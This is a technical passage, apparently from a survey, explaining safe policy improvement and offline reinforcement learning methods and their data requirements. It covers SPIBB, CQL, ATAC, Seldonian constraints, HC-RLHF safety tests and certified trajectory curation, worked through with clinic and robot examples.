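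But deferring so often could make a separate safety test easier. An average trajectory had 58 decisions, so the new policy would change about three of them at most. If doctors already took the recommended action half the time at each of those three points, the largest importance weight would be 8, compared with 2⁵⁸ if the policy changed all 58 decisions this way. The test would still be approximate because the hospital would have to estimate the doctors' action probabilities, which Decision Points RL needs for evaluation but not for training.

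### What memory costs

Large state spaces also arise when the records omit part of the state, because a policy may then need to remember earlier observations. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) represents that memory with a finite-state controller, a fixed set of memory nodes and a rule for moving between them after each observation. It treats every combination of memory node and current observation as a state and then applies SPIBB.

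The guarantee requires that, for some number k, every history longer than k observations leads to the same rewards and future observations as some history of at most k observations. If a drug reaction depends on something that happened ten visits ago, remembering two visits won't satisfy this condition.

Suppose the clinic can make 50 different observations and prescribe four drugs, which gives 200 observation-drug pairs without memory. Remembering the previous observation, or that there wasn't one, multiplies this by 51, to 10,200 pairs, so 10,000 recorded visits would provide an average of about one per pair instead of 50. The threshold number of visits per pair for a given guarantee rises by only about 9%, because the number of memory nodes appears inside a logarithm. But reaching that threshold for every pair could take about 56 times as many visits in total.

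Simão and colleagues ran tests on three small problems, with 500 datasets of each size from 1 to 10,000 trajectories. In a maze where two observations are nearly enough, SPIBB with a threshold of 5 fell below the baseline only in the worst 1% of runs. The other two problems don't satisfy the condition for any k. In one, a voicemail system decides whether to save or delete a message. It can keep asking the user, but it sometimes misunderstands the answers.

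In the voicemail problem, a policy without memory became worse than the baseline when it had more data. The baseline chose some actions at random, which can partly make up for a lack of memory. With enough data, SPIBB no longer had to copy those probabilities, even though the description of the state was still incomplete. It settled on a fixed action for each observation, which performed worse. Raising the threshold to 50 didn't solve this on its own, but raising it and letting the policy remember one more observation did.

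### How far the methods scale

The table shows which obstacle each method removes and what its guarantee depends on.

| Method | Too many states to compute | Too few visits | Main conditions for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS-SPIBB | Removed | Remains | Unlimited simulations |
| Multi-agent version | Removed | Reduced by local counts | Known structure, unlimited simulations and successful coordination |
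| SPIBB-DQN | Removed | Reduced by pseudo-counts | No proof |
| Decision Points RL | Removed in the continuous version | Reduced by averaging returns and pooling nearby states | Similar values in nearby states |
| Finite-state controllers | Remains | Made worse by memory | A short history is enough |

Computers can now apply safe policy improvement's copying rule to enormous simulated problems. The rule has produced better policies from a few thousand trajectories in networks and drone fleets, and from about 10,000 transitions in simple continuous tasks. These successes depend on some situations appearing often in the data, or on structure that lets records from different situations be combined.

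The numerical guarantee has not scaled in the same way. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) found that such guarantees are useful only with huge amounts of data, and the large-scale experiments use thresholds far below what the formulas require. Decision Points RL comes closest to closing this gap, but it still needs hundreds of thousands of visits to each changed state-action pair at γ = 0.95. For a hospital with 500 patient records, its guarantee may be less useful than its short list of recommended changes, which doctors can review individually.

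## Offline learning with pessimism and no certificate

Most offline reinforcement learning methods return a policy without testing whether it beats the baseline. Many have theorems, but these mostly describe how quickly the policy improves as the dataset grows. The methods are designed to prevent the error that made ordinary batch learning fail on the SPIBB gridworld, which was relying on actions recorded only once or twice.

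### Why rarely seen actions look too good

Suppose one drug always earns a reward of 0.5, while ten others earn 1 for a quarter of patients and 0 for the rest. Almost every patient in the records took the best drug, and one patient took each of the others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten inferior drugs earned 1 for its only patient, so a program that picks the drug with the highest average reward in the records will probably pick an inferior one. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. They prove that for every dataset size from 500 records upwards, there is a problem in which the behaviour policy takes the best action more than 90% of the time, yet picking the action with the highest average reward still loses almost 0.3 on average.

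When a task involves several decisions in a row, the error spreads. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, trains each prediction partly on the predicted value of the best-looking next action. That value is often too high, and further training carries the mistake back to earlier states. A program that could act would try the overrated action and correct its prediction, as *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out, but a program limited to a fixed dataset can't.

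The resulting errors can be enormous. On three datasets from a simulated hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues compared predicted returns with the returns the policies earned. A common precaution is to train several networks and use the lowest prediction. With two networks, the predictions were still 3.7 million to 26 trillion too high. With 20 networks, they were about 2,500 to 885,000 too high.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, distinguish this problem, which they call spurious correlation, from a lack of data about what the best policy would do. They prove that pessimism can eliminate the spurious correlation, but that no method can make up for the missing data.

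They divide the practical remedies into two overlapping groups. Some methods keep the new policy close to the recorded actions, as SPIBB does when it copies the baseline. Others lower the estimated values of actions with few records. For a single decision among A actions, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract the penalty

√(ln(2A/δ) / (2N))

from an action's average reward, where N is the number of times it appears in the data. In the example with eleven drugs and a δ of 5%, a drug with one lucky patient scores 1 − 1.74 = −0.74. If the best drug has 1,000 patients, it scores 0.5 − 0.055 = 0.445, so the algorithm chooses it.

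### The objective of conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning or CQL, lowers values without counting visits. It trains a network Q(s, a), which predicts the return after action a in state s, to minimize

α · average over recorded states of [ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) of the recorded actions] + ½ · average over recorded transitions of (Q(s, a) − target)².

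The squared error is the ordinary part of the objective, and its target is the recorded reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. The logarithm is a soft maximum, a smooth quantity slightly above the highest predicted value in a state. Minimizing it lowers the highest predictions, whether or not the data support them. Subtracting the average Q of the recorded actions raises the predictions for actions that doctors often took. The constant α sets the strength of these two adjustments relative to the squared error.

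For each of the four drugs from the SPIBB example, the downward pressure is the drug's share of Σ exp Q, and the upward pressure is its share of the recorded prescriptions.

| Drug | Predicted value | Downward pressure | Upward pressure | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.03 | 0.1 | Up 0.07 |
| B | 2 | 0.09 | 0.4 | Up 0.31 |
| C | 3 | 0.24 | 0.3 | Up 0.06 |
| D | 4 | 0.64 | 0.2 | Down 0.44 |

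Drug D looks best, and CQL lowers its estimated value the most. The penalty would be the same whether D's 20% share represented two patients or 2,000, whereas SPIBB would copy the baseline with two patients and rely on the data with 2,000. CQL therefore depends on a suitable α. In theory, the α needed for a valid lower bound on a policy's value shrinks as visits increase. In the experiments, the program adjusted α automatically for continuous control tasks and used preset values for Atari games.

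Kumar and colleagues show that, with a finite table of states, their method maximizes the return in the estimated model minus a penalty proportional to

Σ over actions of (new probability)² / (behaviour probability) − 1.

This quantity equals the variance of the importance weight for a single decision, so CQL favours policies that would also be easier to evaluate with importance sampling, although it never calculates a weight.

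For the same finite case, Kumar and colleagues prove a limit, similar to SPIBB's, on how much worse the learned policy can be than the behaviour policy. The limit holds with high probability and includes two constants that depend on how variable the rewards and transitions are. Suppose both constants are 1, there are four actions, γ is 0.95 and the largest reward per step is 1. Limiting the loss to 0.1 would then take about 256 million visits to every state if no improvement is predicted, even for a policy close to the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis with deep networks to future work.

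### How coverage determines the data needed

For a single decision, if every penalty is at least as large as the error in the corresponding average, pessimism loses at most twice the best action's penalty, however poorly the data cover the other actions. The chosen action's true reward is then at least its score, which is at least the best action's score. The best action's score is at most two penalties below its true reward, because its average may be too low by up to one penalty and the score subtracts another.

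If the best action makes up a share 1/C of n records, it has about n/C of them, so the loss shrinks as √(C/n). Rashidinejad and colleagues give the precise bound as

2√(C · ln(2A/δ) / n),

which holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ once n is at least 8C · ln(1/δ). With four drugs and 95% confidence, keeping the loss to 0.1 takes about 2,300 × C records. That is 4,600 if doctors prescribed the best drug half the time, and 230,000 if they prescribed it to one patient in a hundred.

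For a sequence of decisions, C is the comparison policy's concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of its visitation frequencies to those in the data. Many older theorems required a limit on this ratio for every policy. Pessimistic methods need a limit only for the comparison policy, a condition known as single-policy coverage.

C can be far larger when the data must cover every choice than when it must cover only the best policy. Suppose doctors choose the best drug at 90% of visits and each of three others at a thirtieth. For one visit, C is about 1.1 for the best drug but 30 if the data must cover every drug. If treatment lasts ten visits and each sequence of drugs leads to a different state, C is about 2.9 for the policy that always chooses the best drug and about 590 trillion for a policy that always chooses one of the others. The clinic has enough data to learn the best policy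 even though it could never estimate the value of that other policy.

The comparison policy doesn't have to be the best one. If the data contain little about the best policy, the algorithm can still perform nearly as well as a weaker policy that the data cover better. C is 1 for the behaviour policy itself.

Long horizons make the data requirement much larger. For problems with S states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a shortfall on the order of

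√(S · C / ((1 − γ)⁵ · n)),

ignoring logarithms. With 25 states, γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the largest possible return is 20. Coming within 2 of the comparison policy would take about 20 million × C transitions if the hidden constant were 1. Their lower bound for any method contains the third power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the fifth, so the true requirement could be about 400 times smaller.

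When the data come from a nearly optimal policy, C is close to 1 and the error can shrink as 1/n. Halving the error then takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. In this case, learning mostly means imitating the recorded actions.

### From a learning rate to a certificate

The clinic still can't calculate C for the best policy. Jin and colleagues give a bound that depends on the particular dataset and doesn't assume C is finite. But the bound still measures how well the data cover the best policy's path, so the clinic can't calculate it either.

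Even if C were known, the theorem could not replace the safety test. It bounds how far the new policy can fall short of a comparison policy. If the comparison policy is the behaviour policy, the bound is still above zero for any finite dataset, so the new policy could be slightly worse than the behaviour policy.

In the single-decision case, the pessimistic score can serve as a certificate because it is a lower bound on the chosen action's true reward. The clinic could compare it with the known performance of its doctors. Using the score this way becomes less practical with many states. Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm for patients in different states, who each receive one treatment, uses the penalty √(2000 · ln(2SA/δ) / N). With 50 states, four drugs and a δ of 5%, a state-action pair needs about 18,000 visits before the penalty falls to 1, the entire range of possible rewards. Reducing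 the penalty to 0.1 takes 1.8 million visits, compared with about 450 if the constant from the single-decision version is used.

The large constant helps prove how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but nobody would choose it for a clinic with a few hundred records per drug, because the algorithm would mostly return whichever drug doctors had prescribed most often. A smaller constant might work well in practice, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

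### Measuring performance against the behaviour policy

If the penalty is too large, an ordinary pessimistic method can choose a policy worse than the behaviour policy. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid this with *relative pessimism*, which applies the caution to the difference between the two policies. Their algorithm, ATAC, evaluates each candidate with a value function f that minimizes

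average of [f(s, candidate's action) − f(s, recorded action)] + β · inconsistency of f.

The difference in brackets measures how much better the candidate's actions look than the recorded ones. The inconsistency is the average squared difference between f and the reward plus f's discounted prediction for the next state. β controls how closely f must fit the data. ATAC then chooses the candidate with the largest average bracketed difference, computed with that candidate's own pessimistic f.

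With unlimited data, the candidate's true value function has zero inconsistency and gives the candidate's true advantage over the behaviour policy, multiplied by 1 − γ. The minimizing f therefore can't overstate that advantage. The behaviour policy scores zero under every f, because its actions match the recorded ones on average. The highest-scoring policy therefore scores at least zero, so its true advantage can't be negative. Like Petrik and colleagues' robust baseline regret, this approach evaluates both policies under the same assumptions about the environment.

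The result holds for every β of zero or more. At zero, the method ignores the rewards and in effect imitates the behaviour policy. But the result requires the set of value functions to contain the true one for every candidate policy, the set of policies to contain the behaviour policy, and the algorithm to find the best solution. A user can include a flexible network in the set but can't verify any of these conditions from the records.

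A finite dataset adds sampling error because it contains only a sample of the behaviour policy's actions. If f lies between 0 and 1 and the dataset has 10,000 independent transitions, the behaviour policy's score can have a standard error of up to 0.005. At γ = 0.95, dividing by 1 − γ turns this into an error of up to 0.1 on the scale of returns. Searching over many policies can make the error larger.

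In the experiments, ATAC beat the behaviour policy over a wide range of settings, including every β from 0.01 to 10 in one task. The plots show the median and quartiles of only ten training runs, so they can't establish a failure rate below 5%, but they suggest that ATAC depends less on careful tuning than ordinary pessimism.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pursue a similar goal by training conservative values on several recorded steps at a time, which draws the estimates towards the behaviour policy's values. They report theoretical guarantees that the learned policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. They also report that the method reduces excessive pessimism and outperforms single-step methods on the D4RL datasets.

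### A recent sample-size bound, factor by factor

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, give a bound for a method that first learns to keep a cost low, such as the number of collisions, and then to increase the reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of transitions needed is

n = (T⁴ / ε²) · d · L · max(c² · C_safe, r² · C_perf).

The maximum means that the harder of the two goals, low cost or high reward, determines the data needed.

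| Factor | Meaning | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| T | Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | 16 times as much data |
| ε | Allowed error in total cost or reward | A quarter as much |
| d | Number of weights in the network | Twice as much |
| L | Number of layers | Twice as much |
| c or r | Largest cost or reward at one step | Up to four times as much |
| C_safe or C_perf | Coverage in the cost or reward stage | Up to twice as much |

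The experiments use γ = 0.995, which makes T equal to 200 and T⁴ equal to 1.6 billion. If costs and rewards are at most 1 per step, the total cost can reach 200. Even with an allowed error of 20, perfect coverage, and a modest network of 20,000 weights in three layers, the formula gives about 240 billion transitions. If the allowed error grows in proportion to the horizon, doubling the horizon requires four times as much data instead of 16 times.

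The number of weights appears in the bound because a larger network can fit more chance patterns. But deep networks often perform well with far less data than such bounds suggest, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be loose. They also say the coverage coefficients can be hard to estimate. They assume the data cover every policy under consideration, which is a much stronger assumption than single-policy coverage.

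The argument also has two gaps. One is that the proof bounds the largest error at any state-action pair by the average error in the data, which the coverage assumption doesn't justify. Even with good coverage, if the value is wrong by 1 at a pair that occurs once in a million transitions and correct everywhere else, the root mean squared error is only 0.001, while the largest error is 1.

The other gap, which matters more for safety, is that the theorem doesn't bound the final policy's cost. It bounds the cost of the policy from the first stage and the reward shortfall of the final policy, but the second stage changes the policy to earn more reward. The algorithm does penalize cost in that stage, and in simulation its average cost stayed below the limit in all 12 tasks of the main comparison. Those results are evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

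### Small datasets and a billion transitions

Experiments show that methods without a certificate can learn useful policies from far less data than these formulas require. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on 1% and 10% of the records a DQN program produced while learning five Atari games. The table compares CQL's scores with those of the better of two methods that don't penalize rare actions.

| Game | CQL, 1% | Best alternative, 1% | CQL, 10% | Best alternative, 10% |
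|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.3 | −6.9 | 18.5 | 15.1 |
| Breakout | 61 | 11 | 269 | 151 |
| Q*bert | 14,012 | 384 | 13,856 | 8,624 |
| Seaquest | 779 | 673 | 3,674 | 3,937 |
| Asterix | 592 | 387 | 156 | 189 |

With 1% of the data, CQL led in every game, and its Q*bert score was 36 times that of the best alternative. With 10%, it led in only three games. The additional data improved CQL's score substantially in Breakout and Seaquest, but its Asterix score fell by almost three quarters. Pessimism helped most when data were scarce, but the results don't support a rule that more data produce a better policy.

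*Sparse-Reg* (2025) reports that offline algorithms can still overfit small datasets and perform poorly on continuous control tasks. It proposes training sparse networks, in which many of the weights are zero. In its D4RL experiments, this greatly improved the results of several algorithms with limited data, but the method doesn't provide a way to tell from the data whether the new policy is better than the old one.

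Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested the opposite extreme by generating up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, compared with about 1 to 5 million in standard collections. The tasks were moving several cubes, solving two button puzzles and walking a humanoid through a maze. The datasets covered the relevant behaviour well, and the algorithms received state descriptions, so they did not have to interpret images.

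None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all four failed completely on the cube task. One keeps its policy close to the recorded actions, and another evaluates only recorded actions during training. The four did not include CQL. Park and colleagues also tried networks with up to 591 million weights, which took eight days to train, but these didn't solve the problem.

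Performance often levelled off well below the maximum as the data grew. If sampling error were the only obstacle, the √(C/n) rule would predict a shortfall about 32 times smaller with a thousand times as much data. Park and colleagues attribute the plateau to the horizon, because methods that train each prediction on the next one can accumulate errors over a long sequence.

They tested this in a simpler task, a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. The correct action moves the agent forward, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. Ordinary DQN passes information about the goal back one state per update, while a second version passes it back 64 states. Both versions fitted their own training targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's predictions were much further from the true returns. Larger networks and slower learning made little difference.

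Shortening the horizon also helped with the robot tasks. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, chooses intermediate goals and learns how to reach each one. It was the only method to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all. It assumes that short segments of the recorded trajectories are close to optimal.

Dropping the certificate can therefore reduce the data needed on small and moderately difficult tasks, sometimes greatly. But on long tasks, the learning method itself can fail even with a billion transitions.

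### Certifying and choosing a policy afterwards

A user can apply the exact safety test to a policy from any of these methods, provided that the test trajectories were not used to train it or choose the settings. The number of test trajectories needed depends mainly on how far the policy departs from the behaviour policy. In the earlier task with 20 decisions, raising the candidate's probability of one action from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the number needed from about 120 to 2 million. A larger α in CQL can reduce this number by keeping the policy closer to the data, but it also leaves less room for improvement.

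For long tasks, even small changes can rule out this kind of test. Park and colleagues' largest manipulation datasets contain about a million trajectories of roughly 1,000 decisions each. If every decision contributed as much variation as in the 0.6 case, the mean squared weight would be about 10¹⁷.

Running the new policy avoids the weights, and roughly 350 patients were enough in the earlier cure-rate example. But those patients would receive a treatment policy that hasn't passed a safety test, and batch learning was supposed to avoid that risk.

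Choosing among several uncertified policies is difficult for the same reason. If a user trains 20 policies with different values of α, network sizes and training times, the one with the highest predicted return may only have the largest overestimate. CQL's predictions don't solve this. On the three hopping-robot datasets, they were 7 to 43 points too low, while those of a more pessimistic variant were 23 to 157 points too low. A lower prediction can therefore mean a more cautious estimate rather than a worse policy.

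Kumar and colleagues note that offline learning still needs a simple way to decide when to stop training, like checking errors on held-out examples in ordinary prediction. Cheng and colleagues call choosing the settings a difficult open question. An analyst can set aside records to compare the policies, as the intensive-care study did with 500 trajectories, but those comparisons again require off-policy estimates. With Hoeffding's inequality, bounding all 20 policies at a joint confidence of 95% takes twice as much data as bounding one, and importance weighting further increases the amount needed.

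Published experiments often avoid the problem of choosing settings without trying the policies by testing them in a simulator. Yang and colleagues tuned their settings by hand and tested the trained policies on simulated tasks. A clinic without an accurate simulator would have to try the policies on patients. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting ATAC at β = 0 and increasing β gradually, since every setting should match or beat the behaviour policy if their assumptions hold.

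Any comparison of data requirements should also count these trials. Testing 20 settings on 100 patients each would use 2,000 patients, almost six times as many as the 350 needed to certify one good policy directly.

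## Certifying a limit on harm instead of an improvement in return

A clinic may only need to show that a new treatment rarely causes a dangerous reaction, rather than that it cures more patients than the old one, and this can take less data. If 59 patients receive the treatment and none has a reaction, the clinic can be 95% confident that the reaction rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

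A stricter limit takes more patients. Certifying a limit of 1% takes 299 patients without a reaction, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the true reaction rate is 2.5% and the limit is 5%, the clinic needs somewhat more than 500 patients for a 90% chance of passing the test, compared with roughly 350 in the earlier cure-rate example. So certifying a limit on harm saves data only if the treatment's true reaction rate is well below the limit.

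### Letting the user define harm

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposed a general framework for such guarantees and named it *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. In the version by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, an algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

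Here D is the dataset, a(D) is the policy the algorithm outputs, and g is the user's measure of harm, defined so that zero or less is acceptable. For a 5% limit on reactions, g is the policy's true reaction rate minus 0.05. The user can set several limits, each with its own δ. The algorithm still optimizes for return, but the guarantee covers only the limits.

The user only has to recognize a reaction in a patient's record and doesn't need to know any policy's reaction rate. The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reaction occurs. The user then has to guess how large the penalty should be, and with limited data the algorithm may still produce a harmful policy. The framework also covers guarantees of improvement, as the special case where the only harm is a lower return than the baseline's.

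Thomas and colleagues tested the framework in a simulator of human metabolism. The policy decides how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, and the harm is low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. Their algorithm used an approximate safety test, and in 200 trials it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. An ordinary algorithm often did, although its reward function penalized low blood sugar. Their algorithm improved on the initial policy with one to five months of data, or about 30 to 150 trajectories of one day each.

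In this example, the limit was the initial policy's own level of harm, so keeping that policy always satisfied it. The initial policy may exceed a fixed limit, however. If the old treatment causes reactions in 8% of patients and the limit is 5%, a clinic that keeps the old treatment after receiving "no solution found" is still above the limit, even though the framework counts that output as safe. The clinic would need a different fallback.

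In some problems, an analyst can measure harm without importance weights. Thomas and colleagues also predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. They defined harm as a difference of more than 0.05 grade points between the average prediction errors for men and women. A prediction doesn't change the grade a student earned, so an analyst can test any candidate on the same records.

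### Testing a language model's responses

A language model has a similar advantage, because it can answer test prompts without users seeing the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes such a model using people's judgments about which of two responses is better. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so each trajectory has a single decision.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* combines this with a Seldonian safety test. Its method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

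1. Train a reward model to predict which responses people find more helpful, and a cost model to predict which they find more harmful.
2. Set aside 4,000 prompts for the safety test.
3. Fine-tune the language model on the other prompts to maximize reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Keep the average cost, plus a safety margin, below a threshold.
4. Generate a response to each test prompt, score it with the cost model, and compute an upper bound on the average cost.
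5. Return the new model if the bound is below the threshold, and "no solution found" otherwise.

The cost model gives each response a score C. The predicted probability that people judge response 1 more harmful than response 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂)),

so a difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The reward model has the same form.

The upper bound comes from a t-test, so the guarantee is approximate, but the approximation should be good for 4,000 independent scores without importance weights. With 4,000 responses and a δ of 0.1, the bound is only 0.02 standard deviations above the sample mean. The paper also gives a finite-sample version based on Hoeffding's inequality, for costs that stay within a fixed range. If that range is ten standard deviations wide, the margin grows to 0.17 standard deviations. A model well below the threshold could still pass, so an exact guarantee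 would be practical here.

The experiments used three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model, each using 1,000 training examples, every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of no failures in 30 trials would be only 4%. But because no candidate exceeded the limit, the trials don't show whether the test would catch one that did.

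Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost during training but has no safety margin or final test. With 72,000 training examples and one trial, HC-RLHF met all five cost thresholds, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

The cost model scored 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as harmless. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared HC-RLHF's responses with Safe RLHF's on 100 test prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF response less harmful on 46 prompts and the Safe RLHF response less harmful on 29, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

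### If the cost model is wrong

The proof defines harm by the cost model's score. The 10% failure rate covers only the chance that the 4,000 test prompts give a misleading average score. If the cost model gives low scores to some kind of harm, testing on more prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Fine-tuning can also make the error worse, because it favours helpful responses with low predicted costs, including any harmful ones that the cost model scores too low. The 30 trials can't detect this problem, because they used the same cost model to decide whether a policy was harmful.

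The threshold is also hard to interpret. Human comparisons determine only differences in cost, so adding 5 to every cost wouldn't change how well the costs fit the comparisons, but it could make a passing model fail. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so it isn't clear how much harm an average cost of zero represents.

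People could label the test responses directly instead. If they found no harmful response among 230, the developer could be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of responses to such prompts are harmful. The guarantee would then no longer depend on the cost model, but it would still assume that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The paper acknowledges that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

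### Selecting safe trajectories to imitate

For a robot, judging a new policy directly means running it. *Certified Safety Curation* certifies the training data instead. Each task has a cost budget, such as 25, and a trajectory is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget. The method works as follows:

1. Ask someone which of two short clips looks safer, for many pairs of clips, and train a network to give each state a safety score that fits the answers.
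2. Score each recorded trajectory by the average over its states.
3. Draw 200 trajectories at random and label each as within or over budget.
4. Select the top 15% of trajectories by score and test whether at most 25% of them are unsafe. If the test passes, widen the selection and test again, up to the top 70%. Stop at the first failure and keep the last selection that passed.
5. Train a policy to imitate the actions in that selection.

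The test is exact because the method draws its sample from a finite set of known size. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories are in the top 15%. With a δ of 10%, the selection passes if at most four of those 30 are unsafe.

Testing several selections usually requires stricter tests, as with the teamwork algorithm's list of candidate policies, but stopping at the first failure removes that need. The procedure can wrongly certify a selection only if it passes the first one it reaches that is too unsafe, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

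### The corridor

The method selects whole trajectories because giving extra weight to individual safe actions can fail over long horizons. *Certified Safety Curation* proves this for a corridor where the state is the step number. At each step the agent takes either a safe or a risky action, and a single risky action exceeds the budget.

Suppose 20% of the recorded trajectories come from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest come from a policy that acts safely 70% of the time. Then 76% of the recorded actions at each step are safe. A policy that imitates all the records acts safely with probability 0.76 at each step, independently of its earlier actions, because the state doesn't contain them. If safe actions get W times as much weight as risky ones, this probability rises to 0.76W/(0.76W + 0.24).

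The table shows the chance that the resulting policy completes the corridor without a risky action.

| Training method | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate every trajectory | 0.4% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Give safe actions 20 times the weight | 73% | 21% | Almost 0 |
| Give safe actions 400 times the weight | 98% | 92% | 45% |
| Imitate only the safe trajectories | 100% | 100% | 100% |

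Keeping this chance at 90% requires a weight of about 300 for 100 steps and 3,000 for 1,000 steps. Selection needs only one completely safe trajectory in the dataset, however long the corridor is.

However, the method's own scores couldn't distinguish the safe trajectories here, because every trajectory passes through the same states and so gets the same score. Someone would have to label them. Selection also depends on the expert, because without one only 0.08% of 20-step trajectories would be free of risky actions, and a dataset of 100-step trajectories would almost certainly contain none.

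In this corridor, an analyst who knew the cost of each action could discard the risky ones. In most tasks, safety depends on a whole series of actions. Even with the true costs, reweighting individual actions led to total costs of 235 and 169 on two simulated robots, against a limit of 20.

### A certificate for the data, not the policy

The certificate covers only the selected trajectories, up to a quarter of which can be unsafe. It doesn't limit the cost of a policy that imitates them. In the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, below the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20.

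Using 200 labels plus the clip comparisons, the method produced policies whose average costs were within budget on 12 of 15 benchmark tasks, but it issued a certificate on only four. On the other 11, it used an uncertified selection. Imitating only the truly safe trajectories, which requires a label for every trajectory, also kept costs within budget on 12 tasks. Three methods that use the true cost of every transition stayed within budget on only five, four and two tasks. The benchmark's own cost function supplied all the labels and comparisons, so the results don't show how the method would handle human errors.

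Another learning method exceeded the budget on two of the four certified tasks when it trained on all the data, but all 36 of its runs stayed within budget when it trained on certified selections instead.

More labels make a certificate more likely. In one navigation task, 200 labels lead to a certificate 66% of the time, and 360 labels raise that to 90%. But on a task where certificates are rare, most of them can be false. In repeated draws of the 200 labels for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the method issued a certificate less than 1% of the time, and every one was false. The guarantee allows this because δ doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are false.

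The paper separately tests the trained policies by running them in the simulator. On 10 of the 15 tasks, a finite-sample bound put the average cost within budget in every training run. A robot's owner would want this kind of certificate, but getting it requires running the policy. An average within budget also allows many individual episodes to exceed it. Across all the tasks, the paper reports a 22% chance that an episode exceeds its budget, compared with 63% for policies that imitate all the data.

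### Limiting how far a policy can move

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the policy itself more cautious. They start with a safe policy, whose harm is known to be below the limit, and a new policy whose harm is unknown. Their method mixes the two by limiting how much more likely the new policy can make each action a in context x:

controlled policy(a|x) ∝ min(new policy(a|x), β · safe policy(a|x)).

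Suppose the safe policy prescribes drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, and the new policy reverses these proportions. If β is 1, the formula gives 10% for each drug, or 50% each after rescaling. If β is 4, it gives 10% for A and 40% for B, or 20% and 80% after rescaling. If β is 9 or more, the formula leaves the new policy unchanged.

To choose β, the method starts with a small value and gradually increases it. At each value, it estimates the controlled policy's harm by reweighting the safe policy's records and adding one imaginary record with the greatest possible harm and the largest possible weight. It stops before this estimate exceeds the limit α. The 2015 policy improvement algorithm also mixes an old and a new policy, but it tests the mixture on separate data.

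Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible harm and ε is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. If α is 5%, B is 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 5.95%. The result holds at finite sample sizes but requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute. The experiments use approximations.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecule design task where some sequences are infeasible. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%. The method controlled this share, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible ones. Limits this high are reasonable when a failure only wastes a test, but not when it injures a patient.

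### Average harm and the chance of exceeding the limit

The two kinds of guarantee use the same limit differently:

- **Average risk:** the expected harm of the returned policy, averaged over all the datasets that might have occurred, is at most α.
- **High probability:** the expected harm of the returned policy is at most α for at least a share 1 − δ of those datasets.

Suppose α is 5%, and a clinic adopts a new drug if none of 19 test patients has a reaction, and otherwise keeps a treatment that never causes one. If the drug's true reaction rate is 6%, the clinic adopts it 31% of the time, since 0.94¹⁹ is 0.31. The average harm is then 0.31 × 6%, or about 1.9%, and no other reaction rate would give a noticeably higher average. The rule therefore satisfies the average-risk guarantee. But it has a 31% chance of adopting a drug whose reaction rate is above the limit, so it fails a high-probability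 guarantee with a δ of 5%. With 59 test patients, that chance falls to 2.6%.

A rule can also satisfy the high-probability guarantee but fail the average one. If on 5% of datasets it returns a policy that harms everyone, and on the rest it returns a policy that harms 5% of people, then on average it harms 9.75% of people.

An average guarantee could suit a company that deploys hundreds of policies, because the failures and successes balance out, but a clinic that will change its treatment policy once has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

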